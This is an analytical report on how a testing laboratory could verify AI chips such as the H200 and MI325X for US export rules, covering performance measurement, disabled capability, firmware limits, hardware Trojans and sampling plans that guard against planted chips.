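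Makers calculate the nominal bandwidth from the memory clock and the width of the connection. The H800 card has a memory clock of 1,593 MHz, moves data twice per cycle and has a connection 5,120 bits wide:

1,593 million × 2 × 5,120 ÷ 8 = 2,039 gigabytes per second.

Luo and colleagues measured about 91 per cent of that. AMD's chips fall further short. On the MI300A, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran reached 3.24 of a nominal 5.3 terabytes per second (61 per cent). *Comparing CPU and GPU compute of PERMANOVA on MI300A* (2025) reports about 3.0 terabytes per second from a STREAM test on the same model. For the MI325X, OwnYourAI's *Characterizing Performance, Power, and Energy of AMD CDNA3 GPU Family*, a commercial site's summary of a technical study, gives a second-hand average of 4.71 terabytes per second, which would be 79 per cent of the 6 terabytes per second that AMD advertises.

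Measured bandwidth also depends on how many requests the program makes at once. *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (2026) reports that, on two H100s, bandwidth peaked when each thread requested a small amount of data and declined as the load grew. The decline remained when the researchers held the total work fixed and reversed the order of the tests. A laboratory therefore needs to try a range of settings and report the highest bandwidth it measures.

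As with computing speed, a measured bandwidth is only a lower bound. The legal limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second is about 8 per cent above the MI325X's nominal figure and 35 per cent above the H200's, so neither chip is as close to it as the MI325X is to the TPP limit. An ordinary H200 could still appear to exceed its declared bandwidth, because sources give slightly different nominal figures. Tom's Hardware puts it at 4.8 terabytes per second, while Ujeniya and colleagues list 4.89. If the exporter declares the first and the laboratory calculates the second, the laboratory's figure will be 1.9 per cent above the declared value.

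Memory capacity is easier to test. The program reserves more and more memory until a request fails, writes a known pattern to every address, and reads it back to check that the memory exists and that no two addresses refer to the same location. A chip that passes with 120 gigabytes can't be one of the H100s in the comparison above, which have 94. The test measures only the memory that the driver makes available, which can be less than the amount in the package. Published capacities for the H200 range from 141 to 144, and some sources count in gigabytes and others in gibibytes, which are 7 per cent larger. The laboratory and the exporter therefore have to agree on the unit and on whether they mean usable or physical memory.

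### Links to other chips and to the host

Interconnect bandwidth covers every connection out of the package, so a laboratory can't measure all of it with a single chip on a simple test board. According to *FinGraV*, each MI300X in an eight-chip server has a link to each of the other seven, with 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. The rule counts both directions, so the links add up to 7 × 64 × 2 = 896 gigabytes per second. The connection to the host computer, a sixteen-lane PCI Express 5 bus, adds a nominal 128, for a total of 1,024. A laboratory that tested one chip through the host connection alone would measure at most an eighth of the total.

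A full test needs a populated eight-chip board, with each chip sending data to and receiving data from all its neighbours and the host at the same time. The makers' communication libraries, Nvidia's NCCL and AMD's RCCL, can generate this traffic. Their quality affects the result, and Patel and colleagues considered AMD's the weaker. OwnYourAI's summary gives 96 gigabytes per second for the two-way host connection of AMD's chips, or 75 per cent of nominal. The laboratory only has to check the links against the exporter's figure. Counting the links and reading their speed settings would probably do this more reliably than a traffic test, as long as every port is connected on the board.

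### Power

A laboratory can measure the declared peak power at maximum TPP with a meter on the module's supply lines, or read the chip's own sensor through the driver, as most researchers do. Ujeniya and colleagues read Nvidia's sensor every ten seconds, which is enough for a steady load but would miss short peaks. The B200 study sampled every ten milliseconds. An external meter takes longer to set up but doesn't rely on the maker's sensor.

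The declared quantity is not well defined, because a chip doesn't reach its highest speed and its highest power at the same time. The H800 card ran fastest on zeros, drawing less than 200 watts. On random numbers, it drew its full 350 watts and ran about 18 per cent slower. Ujeniya and colleagues also found that power varied by up to 100 watts depending on the data. A laboratory that measures power should therefore state which data it used.

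### Why the laboratory depends on the maker

A laboratory that is financially independent of Nvidia and AMD still needs their software to run almost any test. The driver starts the chip, the compiler translates the test program and the library determines which routine runs. Even microbenchmarks go through the maker's tools. *Execution-Centric Characterization of FP8 Matrix Cores, Asynchronous Execution, and Structured Sparsity* (2026) explains that Nvidia gives programmers a stable intermediate language that precisely controls the matrix units, while AMD's programs pass through a general-purpose compiler to the chip's native instructions. The makers' libraries hide much of how a test program runs on the chip.

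Software choices can greatly affect test results. Nvidia's H800 supports an older and a newer set of matrix instructions. Luo and colleagues reached about 95 per cent of peak with the newer set but only 62.9 per cent with the older one, so a laboratory without the new documentation would have underestimated the chip's speed by about a third. On AMD's MI300A, a common 8-bit number format produced invalid results because the hardware uses a different encoding. The default routine in AMD's library was up to 25 per cent slower than the best one available.

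Software problems have already affected the kind of test that a laboratory would need to run on the MI325X. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report that Hanindhito and Patel left 8-bit library multiplication out of their study of that chip because a fault had slowed AMD's software. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis needed a custom software package from one of AMD's principal engineers, built with about 60 commands, to get their MI300X results. Without AMD's help, their measured speeds would have been much lower.

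A chip maker benefits from a high score in a commercial benchmark but from a low one in an export test, because a slower chip looks safer to export. It could get a low score without cheating, by not helping the laboratory improve on the default settings. The laboratory can guard against this by using public software, trying several routines, and comparing its results with published measurements of the same chip model. If an H200 tested 20 per cent slower than those at other laboratories, that would be a reason to look for an error.

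The best-known public results come from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons. They measure how quickly whole systems train or run AI models. MLCommons (2026) updated or replaced five of the eleven data-centre tests in its April round, including tests with large language models and video generation. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the November training round included the H200 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H200. Better software alone had raised results by about 20 per cent for AMD and by 20 to 85 per cent for Nvidia. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports gains of up to 36 per cent for Intel since the previous round.

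The legal TPP of those chips didn't change, so an MLPerf score can't substitute for it. A laboratory could still use MLPerf to check whether a chip is the model it is claimed to be, by running the same test with the same software as a published entry for that model and comparing the results.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Laboratories usually report a result with a margin, such as plus or minus one per cent, which allows for errors in both directions. But most errors in these tests are in one direction: poor software, small matrices, random data, heat and power caps can only make a chip look slower than it is. Repeating a test reduces random scatter but does not remove these effects.

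Results also vary noticeably between chips and within a single chip. Two MI300As differed by up to 4 per cent in library tests. Ujeniya and colleagues found variations of up to 5 per cent within a single chip, and one of their H200s consistently used about 10 per cent more memory power than the others. Scrbak gave the underlying reason in a 2025 talk on chip power: "Frequency is not constant!" A useful test report would therefore give the clock speed during each run, the software versions, the data and the spread between chips. It would present the measured speed as a minimum, list the calculated peak separately, and note which inputs came from the maker.

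A speed test is enough for a fairly confident answer on the H200, which is far below the fixed limit. It can't show whether the MI325X is under the limit, because a 4 per cent difference between two chips amounts to more than 800 TPP points, about ten times the margin. Calculating TPP from the number of compute units, the operations per cycle and the clock speed is more precise. The first two are whole numbers that can be counted, and an error of 0.02 per cent in the clock changes the TPP by only about 4 points. The laboratory could then show that the chip is under the limit at 2,100 MHz, but it would rely on AMD's assurance that the firmware never allows a higher clock.

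## Can a test rule out capability that has been switched off or hidden?

A speed test can't rule out disabled or hidden capability, because a program can use only the parts of a chip that are switched on. Nearly every large AI chip contains computing units that are switched off, and many of them would work if turned on. If the maker or a customer could do that after export, the chip could become more powerful than it was when the laboratory tested it. To establish a chip's maximum capability, a laboratory needs evidence about the silicon itself and about what keeps each limit in place.

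### Why makers switch parts off

Manufacturers switch off parts of chips mainly because of manufacturing flaws. Factories print chips on silicon wafers, and tiny flaws land on them at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. The processor die in Nvidia's H100 covers 814 square millimetres, according to Nvidia (2022). Suppose, for illustration, that a factory left one flaw in every ten square centimetres. A die of that size would then have 0.81 flaws on average, and if the flaws fell independently, only about 44 per cent of dies (e to the power of −0.81) would have none.

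Chipmakers include spare copies of repeated parts so that they don't have to discard every flawed die. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and the module version of the H100 uses 132 of them, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still become a full H100. Nvidia also disables 12 blocks on flawless dies so that every customer gets the same product. If dies average fewer than one flaw each, most of the inactive blocks would work.

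AMD does the same with the MI325X, disabling two of the 40 compute units on each of the chip's eight compute dies "for yield management". ServeTheHome explains that the spare units also let AMD pick the best ones on each die. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement* gives the figures for two newer chips, AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200.

| Chip | Units on the silicon | Units in use | Share inactive |
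|---|---|---|---|
| MI325X | 320 | 304 | 5.0% |
| B200 | 160 | 148 | 7.5% |
| H100, module | 144 | 132 | 8.3% |
| MI355X | 288 | 256 | 11.1% |
| H100, plug-in card | 144 | 114 | 20.8% |

Nvidia has a commercial reason to switch off parts of the die in its H100 card. It sells the same die in a module and in a lower-performance card, and dies with too many faults for the module can go into the card. Nvidia lists the card as having "7 or 8" active groups of blocks, so the inactive blocks are not always in the same places.

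Makers also disable or slow parts of a chip to meet export limits. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the H800 as the replacement for the H100 in China. According to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of lecture slides, the module version of the H800 kept all 132 blocks, but Nvidia cut the speed of its links to other chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. For the later H20, Nvidia left far fewer blocks on and lowered the clock speed. Reactivating blocks that a maker disabled for yield might cause errors. Blocks disabled to meet export limits are more likely to work, so a customer has more to gain from reactivating them.

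### Fuses, firmware and drivers

A maker can build a limit into a chip with fuses, microscopic links that factory equipment permanently alters after testing the die. The chip reads the fuses when it starts and disables the blocks they mark. No later software update can restore a blown fuse, but the limit still depends on the circuit that disables the blocks.

Other limits are in the firmware, which usually sets the maximum clock speed and the power cap. The maker can change both with an update. Nvidia, for example, describes the H200's maximum power as "up to 700W (configurable)". A limit is weakest in the driver on the host computer, because whoever runs the computer can install another version.

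Some spare parts of a chip are designed to be switched on after it enters service, so an inactive part isn't necessarily off permanently. The H100, for example, has spare rows of memory, and when a row fails, the chip replaces it with a spare the next time it starts (Nvidia). This repairs the memory without making it larger.

A test program can't show whether a fuse or firmware has disabled 12 of a chip's 144 blocks, because it finds 132 in both cases. The laboratory has to ask the maker, and the January rule doesn't require the exporter to disclose which it is.

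In 2021, Nvidia tried to make a new graphics card, the RTX 3060, less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. The card recognised the calculations used to mine Ethereum and roughly halved its speed on them. Nvidia described the limiter as a secure check between the driver, the chip and the firmware. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of the driver that lifted the limit on some cards, and by 2022 independent programmers had restored full mining speed. A laboratory that tested the card's mining speed at launch would have correctly reported half speed. The limiter was weak because the chip could still run at full speed if the check was bypassed, whereas a block of the chip that has been fused off is much harder to recover.

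### An H200 with everything switched on

A laboratory can estimate how much difference the H200's inactive blocks would make if they were switched on. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100 with different memory, so Nvidia's documents on the H100 contain most of the figures needed.

Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 108 blocks at 1,410 MHz, or 2,048 per block per clock cycle. An H100 block performs twice as many at 16 bits (4,096) and doubles that again at 8 bits (8,192). In independent measurements, Luo and colleagues found that the H800 card performs about 935,000 8-bit operations per cycle, close to the 933,888 expected from 114 such blocks.

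The H200's datasheet implies two clock speeds. The chip's rated 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second correspond to 132 blocks at 1.83 GHz. The datasheet also lists 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the ordinary arithmetic units. Each block has 128 of these units, and each unit performs two operations per cycle, so 132 blocks would need a clock of 1.98 GHz. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded* reported almost the same clock, 1,982 MHz, for the H100. Nvidia evidently rates the matrix units at a lower clock than the rest of the chip.

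With all blocks active at the higher clock:

144 × 8,192 × 1.98 billion = 2,336 trillion operations per second, so TPP = 2,336 × 8, or about 18,690.

| Active blocks | Clock | TPP | Distance below 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1.83 GHz | 15,830 | 25% |
| 132 | 1.98 GHz | 17,130 | 18% |
| 144 | 1.83 GHz | 17,270 | 18% |
| 144 | 1.98 GHz | 18,690 | 11% |

A fully unlocked H200 would exceed its declared TPP of 15,832 by 18 per cent and still be under the fixed limit of 21,000. To reach that limit, all 144 blocks would have to run at about 2,225 MHz, 12 per cent above the highest clock Nvidia publishes.

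That clock speed may be physically possible, since Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which TSMC makes with a closely related process, is rated at about 2.5 GHz. Power would be the main obstacle, because the H800 card already had to slow down on random data to stay within its power limit. But TPP doesn't account for power, so the conclusion for the H200 still depends on its clock limit, though with much more room for error than for the MI325X.

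The H200 has little hidden capability in its memory. The die has twelve 512-bit memory controllers, or 6,144 bits in total. The H100 uses only ten of them, but the memory clock and bandwidth that Ujeniya and colleagues list for the H200 imply a memory connection about 6,100 bits wide, so all twelve must be on. The memory would have to run about a third faster to exceed the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

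### Chips close to a limit

By the same calculation, however, AMD's MI325X would be about five per cent over the limit. Its TPP would be 22,020 with all 320 units on at the 2,100 MHz in AMD's datasheet.

The definition of TPP adds up performance over all processing units on the chip and doesn't mention inactive ones, so it is legally unclear whether they count. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently doesn't count them, because it named the MI325X as an example of a chip that falls below 21,000. The MI325X has the same 304 active units as the MI300X, which AMD launched in 2023, before the 21,000 limit existed, so AMD had no export reason to stop at that number. AMD's fuses are therefore probably as permanent as any yield fuses. A laboratory certifying the MI325X still has to know that the inactive units were disabled with fuses, which is less important for the H200.

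Nvidia designed the H20 around a limit, as Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) noted. The chip's usual published speed, 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, gives a TPP of 2,368. One of the thresholds in 3A090 starts at 2,400, so a clock increase of 1.4 per cent would reach it. The H200, which uses the same type of die, has almost seven times the TPP. Whether a chip like the H20 can be made to exceed its limit depends almost entirely on how the maker fixed that limit, which an ordinary speed test does not reveal.

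### When a product recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that passed a laboratory test and behaved differently afterwards. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software recognised the official emissions test and fully activated the pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Regulators had tested the cars correctly, but the software could recognise the test because it was public and always the same. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

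In 2013 the technology site AnandTech found that Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone let its graphics processor run at a higher clock speed in certain benchmark programs than in other apps, which made the phone look faster. A chip maker that wanted an export licence would instead have a motive to make its chip slow down when it detected a test.

A laboratory can make the test hard to recognise by writing its own programs, varying the size of the matrices and the data, and including ordinary AI work along with the standard benchmarks. It can also compare its results with those customers get in ordinary use, though this works much better for the widely used H200 than for a chip sold only in China.

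### What could support a ceiling

The maker's documents are the cheapest evidence. Nvidia's public papers were enough for the H200 calculation above, but some of their figures were provisional. In 2022 Nvidia labelled the H100's figures preliminary and its clock "Not Finalized". It later raised the 32-bit figure from 60 to 67 trillion operations per second and lowered the 8-bit figure from 2,000 to 1,979 trillion. The full engineering files would show every block and every fuse. The laboratory would need staff who can read them and, because they are among a chip company's most valuable secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The files also describe what the company intended to build, which may differ from the chip being tested.

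A laboratory can photograph the die to count its repeated blocks without relying on the manufacturer. A technician opens the package and exposes the silicon, where the blocks are visible without the most powerful microscopes. This uses up one chip, worth tens of thousands of dollars, and probably takes several days of skilled work. It takes longer for AMD's chips, which stack their compute dies on top of other dies. The image sets a firm upper limit on the number of blocks in any die of the same design, but it doesn't show which blocks are active or how fast they can run.

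Extra computing power is difficult to hide in a chip. At its rated clock, an H200 would need 176 blocks to exceed a TPP of 21,000, which is 32 more than its die has. The blocks take up so much of the silicon that the extra ones would be obvious in a photograph.

Firmware signing makes it harder for a customer to raise a chip's clock limit. According to the Chinese edition of Nvidia's H100 white paper, the chip checks its firmware when it starts and runs only code that Nvidia has written and reviewed. It also records measurements of the startup process, which a user can compare with reference values to confirm that the chip is in a known state. This step is called attestation, and a laboratory could do it for every chip in a shipment without damaging any. A successful check would show that the chip runs approved firmware, which a customer can't easily replace. But Nvidia supplies the reference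 values and holds the signing keys, so the check can't rule out a later official update with a higher clock limit. The laboratory would also need a commitment from Nvidia not to release such an update, which BIS could make a condition of the licence.

Destructive analysis is the most thorough method. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuits. At a resolution of 5 nanometres per pixel, a single layer of an 814-square-millimetre die would take about 33 trillion pixels, and the die has many layers and 80 billion transistors. A complete reconstruction is therefore unrealistic for a routine shipment. Examining a few small areas, such as the fuses or the clock-control circuits, would be more practical.

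### Looking for hidden circuits

A hidden function, such as a circuit that disables the chip on command, can be much smaller than a computing block. Engineers call a malicious circuit of this kind a hardware Trojan. Performance tests would normally miss it because it does nothing until something triggers it.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well image comparison finds such changes in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made 40 small changes to the designs of four chips, whose smallest features ranged from 90 to 28 nanometres. The other team compared electron-microscope images of the finished chips with the original design files. It found 37 of the changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the building blocks of digital circuits. All three it missed were in the 28-nanometre chip. The results are encouraging for older chips, but Nvidia's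 H100 has much finer features and probably thousands of times as much circuitry.

Some changes are harder to see. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues altered only the chemical treatment of the silicon in certain transistors, which leaves the visible wiring untouched. Other researchers later showed that an electron-microscope technique can reveal these changes. Better instruments may eventually make the search quicker. In 2024 a team led by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland published three-dimensional X-ray images of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the researchers had to cut the sample out of the chip, and it was only a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

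Image comparison also needs a trustworthy design to compare with. It can detect something a factory added to Nvidia's design, but it would miss a function that Nvidia put there itself, because the chip and the design files would match. To find such a function, engineers would have to work out what every part of the circuit is for.

### Suspicion on the buyer's side

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip and submit supporting material. A backdoor is a concealed way to enter or control a system. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. According to TRT World (2025), it said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown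 technologies were mature. In its statement, the regulator did not say it had examined an H20, and it did not identify any circuit or piece of code as a backdoor.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening. Its spokesperson said its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which added that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law. Chinese commentators were harsher. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) described the summons as a sign of "zero tolerance" and quoted experts who expected a proven backdoor to badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide. The risk of that damage is a good reason to doubt that Nvidia would knowingly install a backdoor, but it wouldn't stop a government from tampering with chips in transit.

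The H200's route to China adds to such suspicions because Americans handle the chips on the way. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of networking equipment and installed surveillance devices before sending the equipment on to buyers. No comparable tampering with AI chips has come to light, but a Chinese buyer can't confirm from an American laboratory's certificate that its chips haven't been tampered with, particularly when the certificate covers only performance.

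In a credible security test for the buyer, unlike the US test, the buyer or a laboratory it trusts would choose chips after delivery, compare them with H200s bought elsewhere, and watch what they send over the network for weeks. This might reveal tampering in the United States that visibly changed the hardware or replaced the firmware, but it would not detect a function present in every H200. Attestation wouldn't settle the matter either, because Nvidia controls the signing keys and reference values that protect the firmware from a Chinese customer, and the Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia because it did not trust the company's chips.

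## How many chips must be tested, and who controls the sample?

The number of tests depends on what the laboratory is looking for. About 300 tests are enough to detect a fault that affects one chip in a hundred, whether the shipment contains 10,000 chips or a million. Detecting that someone has planted ten wrong chips among 10,000 takes about 2,600 tests. Neither sample is enough if the exporter can influence which chips the laboratory picks, or swap the untested chips afterwards.

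### Random defects and planted chips

Factories produce random defects at a fairly steady rate, which a sample can estimate well. Missing a few defective chips does little harm, and later shipments give the laboratory another chance to notice the defects. Random defects also hardly matter for export control, because they nearly always make a chip slower or stop it working, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly worried about chips that are faster than declared.

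A chip faster than declared could get into a shipment through a packing mistake or because someone planted it. A planted chip might be a B200 in an H200's housing or an H200 with altered firmware. Whoever plants such chips decides how many to use and where to put them, and may know how many the laboratory will test.

If the laboratory tests 295 chips out of 10,000 and a production fault has affected 100 of the 10,000, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty chip. A cheat who knows the sampling plan can plant only ten chips, which reduces the laboratory's chance of catching one to 26 per cent. With a single planted chip, the chance is 3 per cent.

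Cheating repeatedly is riskier. If someone planted ten chips in each of ten such shipments, the laboratory would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. But this risk may not deter anyone if failed tests go unreported.

### The formula

Let N be the number of chips in the shipment, d the number of wrong ones and n the number that the laboratory tests. If it picks the chips at random, each wrong chip has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. When d is small compared with N, the probability that all the wrong chips stay out is close to (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Call the risk of missing them all β. Solving for n gives

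n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d)).

For 10,000 chips, 100 of them wrong, and 95 per cent confidence (β = 0.05):

n ≈ 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) = 10,000 × (1 − 0.9705) = 295.

| Wrong chips among 10,000 | Tests needed for 95% confidence | Share of shipment | Chance that 295 tests catch at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 295 | 3% | 95% |
| 10 | 2,590 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% | 3% |

*vVote* (2014), a description of a voting system, uses the same approximation to calculate the chance of catching false ballots. Nuclear inspectors use it too. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, derive it from the exact formula and note that it overstates the required sample size by at most three items. For 100 wrong chips, the exact sample size is 294.

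The size of the shipment matters much less when the wrong chips are a fixed share of it. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, calculates that if 3 per cent of items are defective, 98 tests are enough for 10,000 items and 99 are enough for 10 million. When the number of wrong chips is fixed, however, the sample has to grow with the shipment. If ten chips are planted, about a quarter of the shipment must be tested, whatever its size.

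The formula also assumes that the test recognises every wrong chip it examines. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, extends it to instruments that sometimes miss one. If a speed test recognised a wrong chip only half the time, the laboratory would need about 590 tests instead of 295 to find one of 100 wrong chips. If the shipment contained only one wrong chip, testing every chip once would give the laboratory only an even chance of finding it.

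### How many wrong chips would matter?

BIS hasn't said how many wrong chips a test should be able to find. Ten B200s hidden among 10,000 H200s would add only 0.13 per cent to the shipment's total processing performance (TPP), which is too little to make a military difference. If the worry is that Chinese engineers might take apart a single advanced chip, no sample is large enough to rule that out. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, writes in its guidance on border inspections that sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent". But someone smuggling a single B200 would be unlikely to send it through a testing laboratory.

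One possible yardstick is 12 million TPP, the licensing threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies. To add that much to a shipment of 10,000 H200s, an exporter would have to replace about 600 of them with B200s, and about 50 random checks would probably find one. The exporter could instead supply H200s with every block switched on and the higher clock speed. Each would add only about 2,860 TPP, so it would take about 4,200 of them. Six random tests would probably find one, if they could detect an unlocked chip.

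Catching small changes to each chip therefore takes a few very careful tests, while catching large changes takes many quick ones. Krieger and colleagues use this relationship to divide tests of spent nuclear fuel among three instruments. The fastest takes three seconds but detects only a completely missing fuel assembly, while the slowest takes seven minutes and can detect one missing pin. In one example with 2,500 assemblies, they assign 172 to the fastest instrument, 543 to the intermediate one and 379 to the slowest.

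A chip laboratory could similarly read the serial number, memory size and firmware version of every chip, run speed tests on a few hundred, and open one or two to photograph the silicon.

### Testing every chip

Fully testing every chip is expensive, but it costs little compared with the chips themselves. Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (January 2026) put Chinese orders at more than 2 million H200s worth over $54 billion. At about $27,000 each, a shipment of 10,000 is worth about $270 million.

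Much of the work is in handling the eight-chip boards. Suppose it takes two hours to unpack a board, connect its power and cooling, run the computing, memory and link tests on all eight chips, and repack it. The 1,250 boards in the shipment would then need 2,500 hours, or about ten and a half days if ten test stations worked around the clock. At 5 per cent interest, that delay would cost the chips' owner about $390,000, or 0.14 per cent of their value. Staff and equipment would cost more than the delay, but probably still a small share of the chips' price.

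Testing gets harder as more chips are sold. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites some researchers' estimate that the January policy would allow China to buy just under a million H200s. On the same assumptions, testing them all would keep about 30 stations busy all year, which is a large but possible operation. Each extra connection also risks damaging a board. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that Beijing already feared the extra handling could create security risks.

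Testing all eight chips on each selected board saves work but weakens the sample if the wrong chips are grouped together. Suppose the laboratory tests 37 boards, or 296 chips. If the 100 wrong chips were scattered over 100 boards, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If someone had packed them onto 13 boards, the chance would fall to about 32 per cent, and the laboratory would have to test about 257 boards, or some 2,060 chips, to get back to 95 per cent. Picking 295 chips individually avoids this problem, but they would sit on about 266 different boards, so the technicians would have to unpack about as many boards.

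### When a type test is enough

A type test, which examines one chip of a given model, is enough when the question is about the design and the laboratory has good reason to believe all the chips are the same. If one production line made all the H200s and they came directly from Nvidia, one chip shows roughly what the others can do. Testing 295 of them would mostly measure small differences between chips.

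A type test can't detect substitution, and it is unreliable when firmware differs within the shipment. Reading the version on every chip and testing at least one chip with each version would deal with accidental differences. Someone who could falsify the version number would defeat that check, which is a reason to use attestation as well.

The electronics industry already distinguishes parts with a known history from parts without one. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) covers tests for counterfeit components. It applies when a buyer chooses parts that have no documented route back to the original manufacturer, or that came from a broker or independent distributor. CALCE (2022), an engineering centre at the University of Maryland, says the amount of testing required depends on the risk in the supply chain and the importance of the application.

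By that logic, a shipment that Nvidia sends straight from production needs less testing than one from a distributor that has stored the chips for months, but the January rule treats both the same.

AS6171 is also stricter about failures. According to PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors who accredit laboratories, the plan allows no suspected counterfeits in the sample. If the laboratory finds one, it stops testing and notifies the customer, who may reject the lot, enlarge the sample or have every part tested. The laboratory must report every test it performs, so it can't leave out an unfavourable result at the customer's request.

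### What sampling standards would add to the rule

Quality engineers have sampling standards much more detailed than BIS's one sentence on "representative sampling". The tables that the US military developed during the Second World War became Military Standard 105. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains that the American standard ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and the international standard ISO 2859 use the same basic tables. ISO published a new edition of its standard in January 2026, the month the rule took effect. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), the 2003 edition of Z1.4 was still current in April.

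These standards start with an acceptable quality level (AQL), the highest average rate of defects that the customer considers satisfactory over a series of lots. One table gives a code letter for the size of the lot, and a second gives the sample size and permitted number of failures for that letter and AQL. In the copy published by China2West (2015), a manufacturing services company, a lot of 10,000 gets the letter L at the usual inspection level. GMPSOP's *Sampling Plan* shows that L means a sample of 200, of which up to ten may fail at an AQL of 2.5 per cent.

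A plan that tests 200 chips from a shipment of 10,000 and rejects the shipment only if more than ten are wrong would offer almost no protection against planted chips. If 100 of the 10,000 were wrong, the sample would contain two on average, and the chance of more than ten would be less than one in 100,000. If the laboratory tested the same 200 chips but rejected the shipment at the first wrong one, it would have an 87 per cent chance of catching the exporter.

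The tables are lenient because they are designed for honest producers. According to NIST, the customer and producer are expected to agree on the AQL, and the producer's lots will typically meet it. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is intended for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. The first shipments of H200s to China were few and look more like isolated lots. A separate American standard, ASQ's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection of Isolated Lots by Attributes* (1988), covers such lots.

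Other parts of the military standard would be useful to BIS. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defines "representative sampling" as dividing the lot into parts by some sensible criterion, then randomly picking units from each part in proportion to its size. A lot of AI chips could be divided by production date, firmware version or pallet. The standard also says that a lot should consist of one type of product, made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time.

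An older edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 105D*, lets the customer inspect every item for critical defects, meaning those that could endanger people or disable a major weapon, and reject the whole lot if one turns up. Suppliers may resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every item and removing or repairing the defective ones. A chip above the TPP limit could reasonably count as a critical defect.

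Some parts of the standards would not suit the rule. For example, the new ISO edition lets inspectors skip some lots from suppliers with a good record, but BIS requires a review of every shipment.

BIS could also set how reliably testing must detect wrong chips, instead of setting the sample size. The European Union does this for measuring instruments such as electricity meters. Under its directive, a batch in which 7 per cent of the instruments are faulty can have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) is about finding the smallest samples that satisfy the directive's conditions. By the formula above, 42 instruments from a large batch would be enough if the plan tolerated no failures. A similar rule for AI chips might require a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong chip if 1 per cent of the shipment is wrong. Every laboratory would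 then need to test about 295 chips from a shipment of 10,000.

### Who lists the chips and who draws the sample

A random sample must be drawn from a complete list of the chips, because an exporter could keep planted chips from being selected by leaving them off the list. The exporter is best placed to supply the serial numbers, ideally from the manufacturer's production records. The laboratory would then count the chips and compare the list with the serial numbers on the modules and in their electronics.

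The exporter also has to finalise the list before anyone knows which chips the laboratory will test. The Department of Defense allows inspectors to draw samples either while a lot is being assembled or afterwards. Drawing them afterwards is safer because a cheat could otherwise add chips after the sampling.

Even if the laboratory draws the sample, it works for the exporter, and its technicians may take chips from the most convenient boxes. An exporter who expects this can hide the planted chips at the bottom of a pallet. *MIL STD 105D* requires inspectors to select items at random, without regard to their quality. Inspectors may still want to sample more heavily from suspicious boxes. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) allows some items a higher chance of inspection than others, but warns against excluding any item that could be the one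 sought.

A method designed for digital data would prevent either party from choosing the sample. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026), the owner of the data registers a fixed list with several independent servers. A public network issues a new random number every three seconds, and one issued after registration determines the sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation later. If the owner can't produce a selected item, the audit fails.

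The exporter could register the chips' serial numbers with BIS and the laboratory, and a random number generated afterward could be used to select 295 of them. This would prove only that the sample was drawn fairly from the list, so someone would still have to check that the list matched the chips in the boxes.

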